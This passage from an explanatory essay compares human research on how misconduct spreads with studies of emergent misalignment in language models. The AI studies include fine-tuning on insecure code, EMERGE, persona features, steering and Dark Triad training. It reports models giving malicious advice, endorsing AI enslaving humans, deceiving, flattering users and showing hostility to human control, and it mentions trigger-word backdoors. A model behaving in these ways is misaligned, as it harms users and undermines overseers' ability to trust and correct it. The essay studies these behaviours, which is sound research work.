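Whether people follow a first wrong with another or try to compensate for it might depend on how they think about it. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, argue that people act more consistently when they connect what they did to their values than when they think about it concretely. This fits a 2013 experiment in which people recalled something unethical they had done. Those who focused on abstract values then shared less money and cheated more, while those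 who focused on the immediate consequences shared more and cheated less. But across all the experiments that began with a wrong, Ferguson and colleagues found a similar amount of compensation whether the first task drew attention to the person's identity (0.18) or to the act (0.24).

### Retractions and failed replications

Some famous findings about everyday dishonesty are unreliable. In 2012, five researchers reported that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. Government agencies adopted the practice. All five researchers later joined Kristal, Whillans and colleagues on *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), which reported no effect in five new experiments with 4,559 people or in a direct replication with 1,235. People also questioned whether the original paper's data were genuine,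 and *Ted-talking purveyors of fake data who write books about lying and rule-breaking* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the paper was retracted.

Another well-known experiment, from 2008, found that people cheated less on a puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. FORRT's replication database entry *The Dishonesty of Honest People* lists a joint attempt by 19 laboratories to repeat the experiment with 4,674 participants. Those given the moral reminder claimed to have solved slightly more puzzles than the other participants, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

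The problem extends beyond a few papers. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles and concluded that many studies with weak results were missing and that few of the published findings would replicate. Of 61 articles with several results, 11 had some that looked too good to be true.

Neither the signing study nor the Ten Commandments study supports any of the conclusions about escalation or compensation. But Dan Ariely, who coauthored both, also coauthored the jar experiment and the dots experiments. This is a further reason to want independent teams to replicate those experiments, though it is not evidence against them.

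### From one kind of wrong to another

Most escalation experiments repeat the same task, so they can't show whether dishonesty spreads to other kinds of behavior. People who tell larger lies about jars of pennies, for example, may not become more dishonest about anything else. Garrett and colleagues suggest that a weaker amygdala response might also lead to more risk-taking or violence, but they did not test this.

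The experiments that start with a wrong are more relevant, since many of them use a second act of a different kind. If wrongdoing spread, people in these experiments should have behaved worse than the comparison group. Instead, Ferguson and colleagues found that they compensated by behaving better, with an effect of 0.30 when the two acts were of different kinds and 0.22 when they were of the same kind. But in most of these experiments the second act was a good one, and a change in how much people help does not necessarily mean a change in their willingness to steal.

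One famous result that seems to show misconduct spreading is poor evidence about what follows a transgression, even if it holds up. *The Counterfeit Self* reported that people wearing sunglasses they believed were fake cheated more on several tasks than people wearing the genuine brand, but the researchers supplied the glasses and the wearers had done nothing wrong. Given the state of this literature, the finding would also need a large independent replication before anyone relied on it.

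The third dots experiment, by Reeck and Ariely, includes a more useful test, although they designed it for another purpose. They asked participants afterward how they would feel about taking a ream of paper from work. Continuous cheaters judged the theft about as harshly as everyone else, but they expected to feel 0.60 standard deviations less ashamed. Cheating might have reduced their shame, or people who feel little shame might be more willing to cheat.

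Random assignment could separate these explanations, because the on-screen feedback changed how many people cheated. The two feedback groups did not differ in their views about taking paper. But the feedback changed the share of continuous cheaters by only 35 percentage points. Even if continuous cheating had caused the whole difference in shame, the groups would have differed by only about 0.21 standard deviations, which is too little to detect reliably with 79 people. Taking paper was also hypothetical, so the experiment measured attitudes rather than theft.

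None of these experiments gives good evidence that committing one kind of wrong makes people commit another. They don't rule out a small effect, but they make it unlikely that one ordinary lie leaves most people much more willing to commit wrongs of all kinds.

### Pennies and serious harm

Even a firm laboratory result might not apply to crime. In the second dots experiment, a perfectly honest player earned $3.20 and one who always chose the better-paid side earned $5, so lying could add only $1.80. Nobody lost a job or was hospitalized, and no victim complained. In the jar experiment, 45 percent of participants later said they had thought the study was about dishonesty or trust. Some may have treated lying as part of the game, although the participants who suspected this lied no more than the others.

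Higher stakes could change the result in either direction. A person who feels little guilt about 5 cents has little guilt to lose, so a serious first offense might change him more. But after a serious offense he might also fear punishment or see someone suffer, and either could stop him from going further.

People who commit large frauds often say that they began with small ones. *The Slippery Slope* opens with corporate scandals that observers have described this way. But these stories come only from people who kept going. Thousands of people may pad one expense claim and stop for every one who goes on to commit a major fraud, and nobody writes about them. Some white-collar offenders also committed a serious offense without starting small, like the contractor who joined a bid-rigging scheme when his business was failing.

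## What narrow bad training does to language models

Researchers can fine-tune some copies of a language model on examples of misconduct and others on harmless examples, then test all of them on something unrelated. Psychologists can't run a similar experiment on people, which would mean assigning volunteers to commit a serious wrong and then watching what they do next.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

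Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for code and the answer contained a security flaw. For example, one answer copied a file as requested but also let anyone on the computer alter the copy. The requests never mentioned security, and the answers never pointed out the flaw.

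After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new programming requests. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers were malicious. GPT-4o suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, encouraged a bored user to look for expired medicines, and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

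About 20 percent of the answers to these questions were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were harmful or hostile to people, compared with none before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 but close to zero for weaker models. The researchers had also chosen a second set of 48 questions in advance. A referee noted in the paper's *Peer Review File* that in the first version of the study, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to this second set at most about 3 percent of the time.

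Models trained on similar secure code did not show the effect, so training on code alone does not cause it. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not show it when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. The code was identical, so the context must have made the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the implied intent matters, since someone who slips flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious and a teacher is not. The referee objected that the requests for a class may have given the model strong cues that the context was harmless.

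The researchers also compared the insecure-code models with "jailbroken" models, which they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken models complied, but did not give the same malicious answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code models usually refused openly harmful requests, yet volunteered harmful advice. This counts against the referee's suggestion that the insecure-code training had mainly removed a learned habit of refusing.

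### Misbehavior in a minority of answers

After fine-tuning, only about a fifth of GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were misaligned. The misconduct had spread beyond code, but the model was still more than four times as likely to write insecure code when asked for code as to give a misaligned answer to one of these questions.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question well one time and badly the next. If every answer had a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, someone who asked two questions would probably see no misaligned answers, while someone who asked ten would see at least one 89 percent of the time.

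The rate also depends on how closely a question resembles the training examples. GPT-4o misbehaved more when Betley and colleagues asked it to give the same answers in a programming format. When they trained it on lists of numbers, many with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911, misalignment was most common on questions with the same structure as the training examples. Researchers can also train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appears in the user's message. A short test with ordinary questions could easily miss the misbehavior.

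Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues describe follow-up studies in which models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips showed misalignment rates of up to 40 percent. In another study, the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure, so a few bad examples in a large set may have little effect.

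### New topics and new kinds of misconduct

A model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice might also give dangerous advice about home repairs, which is the same misconduct on a new topic. If the model started to lie or insult people, the misconduct would have spread in a stronger sense, to new kinds of behavior.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on either unsafe advice or sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) and studied how the behavior spread to other topics. The more often a model showed the behavior on the training topic, the more often it showed it on others, and this relationship followed roughly the same curve in different models. Sycophancy spread almost completely, while unsafe advice spread less, especially when training changed only the model's last few layers. The study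 did not test whether training on unsafe advice also leads to sycophancy or any other misconduct.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured different kinds of misconduct with a set of tests called EMERGE. They took eight models that anyone can download and modify, and fine-tuned each separately on 13 sets of bad examples, including insecure code, wrong mathematics and incorrect legal advice. They asked 3,202 test questions about eight behaviors, leaving out questions on the topic of the training. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained a matched control on the same requests with good answers.

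The table shows the average change in each behavior as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a model that deceived in 60 percent of tests before fine-tuning and 80 percent afterward would score 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 points. A negative score means the behavior improved.

| Behavior | After bad examples | After matched good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
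| Hallucination (making up facts) | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Hostility to human control | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | 0.04 | −0.02 |

On average, bad examples increased every behavior, while good examples on the same topics barely changed most of them. The models in each comparison were identical before training, so this is strong evidence that narrow bad training can cause several kinds of misconduct.

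The deception scores make modest increases look large, because the models already deceived in 40 to 70 percent of tests before fine-tuning, so a small rise covered much of the remaining range. Hallucination is an ambiguous sign of misconduct, since a model might give false answers because it has lost knowledge. But the models' performance on standard ability tests changed little on average, and those changes were only weakly related to hallucination.

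The average score across all behaviors and training sets differed greatly between models: 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because it also did worse on the standard tests. Gemma-4-31B's misconduct hardly spread beyond deception, on which it scored 0.43. It scored no more than 0.07 on any other behavior.

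Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, with a score of 0.001. It may be unusually resistant, but Domingues and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation. Their fine-tuning method attaches small adjustable parts to a model, and these parts didn't reach much of Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design.

Training on the insecure-code examples had surprisingly little effect on these eight models. Their average rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0.00 afterward, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18. The GPT-4o result is therefore a poor guide to how the same examples will affect another model, and a model can pass the original test even if it has changed in other ways.

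### How many dimensions the behaviors have

If all eight behaviors rose and fell together, a single number could describe how far a model had gone wrong. Domingues and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the behaviors that captures the most variation, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component explained 77.5 percent of the variation and rose with all eight behaviors. If every pair of behaviors were equally correlated, that correlation would be about 0.74.

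Effective dimensionality summarizes how evenly the variation is spread over the components. If *s* is each component's share,

effective dimensionality = 1 / Σ*s*².

Effective dimensionality uses the same sum of squares as the diversity index, with components in place of types of offense. It would be 1 if one component explained everything, and 8 if eight components each explained an eighth. In EMERGE, the three largest shares were 0.775, 0.098 and 0.041. The squares of all eight shares add up to about 0.61, and dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective dimensionality of 1.63. When the researchers shuffled the data to break the links between behaviors, they got 7.38.

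The behaviors therefore moved largely together, but deception and CBRN risk varied partly on their own, with deception dominating the second component and CBRN risk the third. This separate variation matters when choosing a test. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

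### Differences between models and changes within one

Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each training set before the analysis, so most of the remaining variation was between models. Ministral-3-14B changed a lot on most behaviors and Qwen3.8-27B on none, which is enough to make the behaviors correlate, as theft and assault did in the invented town. The first component therefore does not show that 77.5 percent of a model's misconduct has one source. The comparison with matched controls is better evidence that misconduct spreads, because it measures how training changes a given model.

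In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) compared 24 finished models using 904 conversations that tested 37 behaviors under pressure. They did not fine-tune any of the models. In one conversation, a user asks for help pitching a business that loses $90 on every customer, then cites more and more impressive experience when the model objects. A model does well if it keeps pointing out the problem.

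Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on others. About 95 percent of the correlations between behaviors were positive. The first component explained 60.2 percent of the variation, and the second explained 7.8 percent. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor and compare it to the general factor in intelligence tests.

Self-preservation seems to be nearly unrelated to the general factor. It was the only behavior with a negative loading, but at −0.11 the loading is too close to zero to interpret in either direction, especially with only 24 models. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that better-behaved models show less self-preservation. Their scoring guide, however, gives the highest marks to models that support keeping an off switch, so a negative loading should mean the opposite.

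The general factor partly reflects how capable the models are. Among the 19 models scored on a separate capability index, that score had a correlation of 0.72 with the factor, so the two share about 52 percent of their variation. More capable models may simply be better at detecting users' attempts to manipulate them.

Shared training methods could explain much of the rest. A company that works hard to stop its model from lying probably also trains it to protect private data and resist manipulation. Honesty, privacy protection and resistance to manipulation would then correlate across companies' models even if training a model on one had no effect on the others. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. A factor that arose this way could help a customer choose between models, but it could not predict what would happen if someone fine-tuned one of them on insecure code.

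### AI judges

The insecure-code experiment, EMERGE and the 24-model comparison all used language models to score most of the answers. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how harmful each answer was from 0 to 100. If a judge rates blunt answers more harshly, a blunt model will look worse on every behavior, and the behaviors will seem more closely related than they are. Candor can have the same effect in surveys of employees, because candid people admit to more of every behavior.

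Petrova and Burden compared the scores from their AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with human ratings of 50 of the conversations and found a high correlation (0.84). But the judge and the human raters rarely agreed on which specific faults a model had shown, so the overall scores are more trustworthy than the reasons behind them. Another AI judge, GPT-5.2, ranked answers in a similar order but scored them 0.63 points lower on average on the five-point scale. The share of answers that count as failures therefore depends partly on the judge.

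EMERGE used two AI judges from different companies, and their overall scores for each model were almost the same. The ranking of the models also stayed nearly the same when the researchers changed the cutoffs for counting an answer as misaligned. This is reassuring, but two AI judges can make the same mistakes, and only one person checked their judgments.

EMERGE also excluded incoherent answers. For Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 27 percentage points after fine-tuning, and the remaining answers may not be typical. The researchers trained each model only once on each set of examples, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between training runs.

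### Dark Triad training and steering

Two studies of the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) used questions with a fixed set of answers, so no AI judge was needed. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models on statements from personality questionnaires, each paired with the answer someone with an extreme level of the trait would give. The Machiavellianism set had only 36 statements. They then gave the models a different questionnaire, which scores each trait from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the average scores rose.

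| Trait in training | Rise in Machiavellianism | Rise in narcissism | Rise in psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 1.49 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Narcissism | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Psychopathy | 1.23 | 0.79 | 1.42 |

Training a model on any one of Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy raised its scores on all three. Psychopathy scores rose the most each time, perhaps because they started lowest. Machiavellianism scores ended highest each time, even when the training was on another trait. Models trained on the opposite answers scored lower on all three traits than they had before training.

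Lulla and colleagues also tested models trained on about 140 statements covering all three traits. These models told self-serving lies 48 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the original models. They approved of harmful acts with little benefit 44 percent of the time, up from 22 percent, and of harmful acts that served a greater good 72 percent of the time, up from 50 percent.

Some of these changes could be due to damage to the model rather than darker traits. A model that picked between two answers at random would lie and approve of harm about half the time, so training that simply made the answers more random could produce the first two increases. The third increase is harder to explain this way, because that rate moved away from 50 percent. The training was also less narrow than training on insecure code, since questionnaires about these traits ask directly about manipulating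 people and feeling superior to them, so it is less surprising that a model trained to endorse manipulation also endorses harm.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, changed the behavior of Llama-3.3-70B without training it. They identified three features, or patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a recognizable idea, that were more active when it answered questionnaires as a ruthless character than as a kind one. They labeled these features manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences. They then strengthened them while the model answered new questions, a technique called steering.

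On 12 questions about everyday dilemmas, the average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15, where 5 is the worst possible. For example, the model became much more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage. But its answers to the two questions about deception and its choices in a game that rewarded lying did not change. Strengthening the "acting without consequences" feature made the model more aggressive and callous, while strengthening "manipulation and control" made it more exploitative but no more aggressive. Berg and Lulla conclude that antisocial tendencies in this model have separable parts.

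The evidence that the features have different effects is suggestive, but the finding on deception is weak. The model made the same choices in the lying game even when the researchers told it to be deeply Machiavellian, so the game may not be able to detect a change. The two questions about deception are more sensitive, because the same instruction raised the average on the dilemmas to 4.83, which is possible only if both of those answers got worse. The claim that steering did not affect deception therefore rests on those two questions.

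The result also depends on what counts as deception. Steering made the model more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue, which Berg and Lulla classed as exploitation, and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which they classed as a moral dilemma. Many people would call both deceptive. As with crimes, the choice of categories can make misconduct look more specialized than it is.

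Llama-3.3-70B was also one of the eight models in EMERGE, where fine-tuning on bad examples raised its deception score by 0.45, more than any of its other scores. Fine-tuning can therefore make this model more deceptive, and the three features that Berg and Lulla strengthened may have little to do with deception.

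## Whether human clustering predicts broad misconduct in language models

Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice can make a language model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The clustering of human misconduct might explain why, if three premises hold:

1. People who do one kind of wrong are more likely to do others.
2. Language models learn this association from text about people.
3. Fine-tuning works as evidence about the character of the assistant that a model portrays.

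Training a model to sabotage code should then make it more likely to lie and give dangerous advice, much as learning that a stranger is a thief makes people trust him less in other ways.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. In the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict text, which requires it to represent many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training shapes one character into the assistant that users talk to. On this view, fine-tuning on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Writing insecure code and wanting to harm humans go together because "a person who does one is more likely to do the other".

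The same reasoning applies to changes unrelated to misconduct. Marks and colleagues mention a model that was trained on archaic names for birds and then also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a writer in the 1880s might.

### How examples could reveal a character

Suppose the assistant could be any of 1,000 characters, of whom one is malicious and 999 are careful. The odds of malice are 1 to 999. Suppose also that the malicious character is ten times as likely as a careful one to put a security flaw in code when nobody asked for it. By Bayes' rule, each flawed example multiplies the odds by ten:

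odds after *n* examples = (1/999) × 10ⁿ.

After three examples the odds are 1,000 to 999, or about even.

If the user asked for insecure code, a careful character would supply it too. The examples would then be equally likely from either character, so the odds would stay at 1 to 999. Marks and colleagues give this explanation for inoculation prompting, in which developers rewrite the requests in the training data to ask for the bad output. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. For the same reason, training models on insecure code requested for a computer security class did not make them broadly misaligned.

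The result also depends on which other characters are possible. The last column of the table assumes that 50 of the 999 are careless and write flawed code as often as the malicious one does.

| Flawed examples | Chance of malice: flaws not requested | Chance of malice: flaws requested | Chance of malice: not requested, 50 careless characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
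| 3 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

When careless characters are included, the chance of malice never rises above 1 in 51, because carelessness explains the flaws equally well. The examples can favor malice only if they contain something that carelessness doesn't easily explain, such as a flaw in every answer. This may be why one study found broad misalignment only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure.

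The calculation is too simple to describe real training. If each of 6,000 insecure examples counted fully, malice would be certain, but GPT-4o misbehaved in only a minority of its answers. Good examples also have more influence than a simple count would suggest. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict view of fine-tuning as Bayesian updating is probably too strong.

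### What correlations across people can predict

There is little evidence that one kind of offense causes another in people, but the argument doesn't depend on such causation. In the invented town of reckless and cautious men, forcing a cautious man to steal would not make him violent. But someone who hears that a stranger from the town stole something this year should raise their estimate of the chance that he is reckless from 20 to 71 percent, and so think him more likely to be violent too.

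If fine-tuning works as evidence, the model is like the person who hears about the theft, not the man who is forced to steal. Correlations across people could then predict the effects of training a single model, even though they can't predict the effects of changing a single person. This depends entirely on the third premise, because the human correlations need not apply if fine-tuning changes a model in some other way.

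Human clustering is also a weak reason to expect malice. Much of the clustering seems to come from poor self-control, and a reckless character might give hasty advice or lose his temper without wanting to enslave humanity. Some of it comes from opportunity, which has no clear equivalent when every model gets the same test questions. The links between behaviors can also be weak, as they are between Chicago police officers' misconduct and their use of a website for affairs. A model that had learned only such links would predict that a man who sabotages code behaves normally in most other situations.

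Lulla and colleagues compared people and models more directly. They gave 318 people a Dark Triad questionnaire, along with tests of empathy, risk-taking, moral judgment and lying. In people, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than either was to narcissism. The fine-tuned models showed the same pattern. Training a model on Machiavellianism or psychopathy raised its score on the other trait by an average of about 1.5 points on the five-point scale, compared with about 1.0 for each pair that included narcissism.

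This is some evidence that human correlations predict which traits move together in a model, but with only three pairs of traits, the right pair would come first by chance a third of the time. Other similarities are weaker. Models trained on narcissism told the most self-serving lies, and such lies also helped predict narcissism in people. But the human measures together predicted narcissism in new participants no better than guessing the average. The models' training data also probably included psychologists' descriptions of all three traits, so the models could have learned the pattern from those.

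### Crime rates and fictional villains

Novels, fan pages and opinion columns are not records of how often real offenders commit each crime. Fictional villains often lie, steal and kill, so different kinds of wrongdoing may cluster more strongly in fiction than in life. If language models learn from such characters, training them on one narrow kind of misconduct could make them malicious, even though most real offenders are merely impulsive.

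In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of text behind emergent misalignment. They compared models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice to find features that training on bad advice had strengthened. Then they strengthened some of these features one at a time in models that still behaved well. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62 percent, compared with the 35 percent that fine-tuning had produced.

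The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. They found fictional villains, stories of domination and abuse, and sarcastic commentary, often on blogs and fan pages. This fits the idea that models learn about bad characters partly from fiction. But the researchers had favored features whose descriptions mentioned things like manipulation and harmful content, so the villains are not surprising. The models' training data are also secret, and a document that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it.

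Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce clear misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into answers to questions. When an AI model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, up to 10 percent of Gemma 3 27B's answers were misaligned after training on them, compared with 4 percent when the AI worked from random documents. Both the villainous content and the way it was written therefore affected the result.

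A better test is to change the text used in the first phase of training. Marks and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to this text. The finished assistant behaved worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. This is good evidence that models learn character from text, but the added text was about machines rather than people. Stories about machines also seem to influence models in other ways. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, which is a standard goal in stories about AI taking over the world.

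### Persona features and subspaces

To test the third premise, researchers have looked inside models for something like a character. Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice and identified ten features that strongly controlled its misalignment. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The researchers also trained o3-mini by rewarding it for wrong answers, and references to a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its written reasoning.

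Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a persona pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The differences in the model's activity defined a persona subspace, a small set of directions among the thousands in which its activity can vary.

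When Nadaf removed this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

This is strong evidence that something already in the model carries the misconduct from one topic to another, but weaker evidence that it is a malicious character. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to behave badly at all. He defined the subspace by contrasting reckless with cautious speakers, so it could represent weak restraint rather than a wish to harm. All the results come from one model.

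Some of Nadaf's other results are hard to reconcile with the persona explanation. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the same code presented as educational material, as the explanation predicts. But the first step of training on harmless chat pushed it further than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5 to 8.0 percent. If implied intent caused the misalignment, the educational version should have produced less of it.

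### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that bad behavior spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. For each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on that prompt and its average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, so answers to more distant prompts tended to be less evil.

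This correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each model where the relationship was strongest. But the relationship appeared in every combination and was almost absent before fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to be an accident.

The format of the training data also matters. When Li and colleagues kept the content but changed its form, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. The internal changes also differed between kinds of training. The researchers identified the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misalignment rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, when it should have fallen if both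 models had simply adopted the same evil persona.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that they had only instructed to be evil. Distance predicted evil answers in the fine-tuned models (average correlation −0.75) but not in the instructed ones (−0.08), and they take this as evidence against a general evil persona. However, the correlation in the instructed models varied widely, from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, fine-tuning and the instruction produced almost the same correlation.

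How widely a trained behavior spreads may depend on the character the model plays during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to flatter users, mention goblins and show other behaviors under 15 different instructions about which character to play. The closer the character was to the model's default assistant, the more widely the behavior spread to other characters. In Qwen3-4B, a character's distance from the default had a correlation of 0.72 with how narrowly the behavior stayed with that character. The effects of bad training might therefore spread widely because it usually changes the default assistant, which influences nearly every conversation. But some of the behaviors in the study were harmless, so wide spread is not by itself a sign of a bad character.

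### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but it often learns something broader. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by Anna Soligo and colleagues, models learn the narrow solution only when training also penalizes changes in their predictions. The general solution fits the training data more efficiently and is less affected by small disturbances. One plausible reason is that the narrow solution also requires the model to learn which questions are medical.

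This account explains why misconduct spreads, but not why the resulting behavior resembles a villain's. It is compatible with persona selection, because reusing a bad character that the model already represents may be efficient.

Soligo and colleagues also report that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict emergent misalignment. The analogy with human character therefore deserves less credit for explaining it afterward, just as self-control theory deserves less credit for explaining versatility after it was known.

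### Models that describe themselves as harmful

If bad training changes the assistant's character, models might also describe themselves differently. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. The models rated themselves on scales such as honest to dishonest and good to evil, where 1 was the worst score. Their average rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first fine-tuning and fell to 0.19 after the retraining. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and harmful behavior had a rank correlation of 0.79.

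This looks like the deviant self-concept of labeling theory, except that nobody had labeled the models. But in both people and models, a self-description can reflect conduct without causing it. The retrained trivia models rated themselves at 0.14 while their harmfulness score was still 0.43, so their self-descriptions had improved more than their behavior.

Some models misbehave while describing themselves as good. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked each version whether it was more like a well-behaved or a badly behaved AI system. Versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the badly behaved one at least 96 percent of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice never did. Yet when each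 test question was asked ten times, the security version gave at least one harmful answer to 97 percent of the questions, and the legal version to 92 percent.

Models can therefore misbehave broadly without having a bad self-concept. The result is also evidence against the idea that every kind of bad training brings out the same evil persona, though not against personas in general. A deceptive character might claim to be well behaved, while an openly malicious one might admit that it isn't. Self-descriptions are a poor test of the persona explanation because it fits either answer.

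Bad training may also damage a model's ability to represent characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. They think this damage occurs alongside a shift toward darker characters. The damage could make changes in self-description look larger than they are, because a model that gives more extreme answers to every questionnaire will describe itself in more extreme terms.

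### Predictions that differ

The distance explanation predicts that misconduct will spread to prompts that resemble the training data. The efficiency explanation predicts that it will spread when a general solution is easier to learn than a narrow one. Only the persona explanation predicts that behaviors will spread together because people associate them with the same sort of character, even if they have little else in common. One example is the model that learned old bird names and then described a country of 38 states.

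Researchers could test this more carefully with bad medical advice, by training one model to tell patients to skip necessary treatment and another to recommend expensive, unnecessary tests. The topic and format would be nearly the same, so if misconduct spreads only according to distance from the training data, both models should misbehave on similar questions. If training instead selects a character, the first model should become reckless about other things, such as driving and investments, while the second should become greedy or overcautious.

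The persona explanation also predicts that training on the same false statement will cause more misalignment when the statement implies dishonesty, because lying, unlike being misinformed, is evidence of bad character. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on two sets of examples for each of 12 false facts. One set came from a model told to assert the falsehood without admitting that it was false, and the other came from a model told about an imaginary world in which it was true. Both sets covered the same kinds of questions at similar length. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

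However, persona traits measured in the training data did not predict which dataset would cause more misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the cause is a conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. Such a conflict could cause misalignment without changing the model's character.

Researchers could also test whether models learn more from real offenders or from fictional villains. They could train one model on impulsive wrongs, such as insulting someone in an argument, and another on wrongs that take patience, such as a long fraud. If the patterns of real crime matter more, the first model should become hasty and careless, and the second should become better at sustained deception. If fictional villains matter more, both should become broadly malicious.
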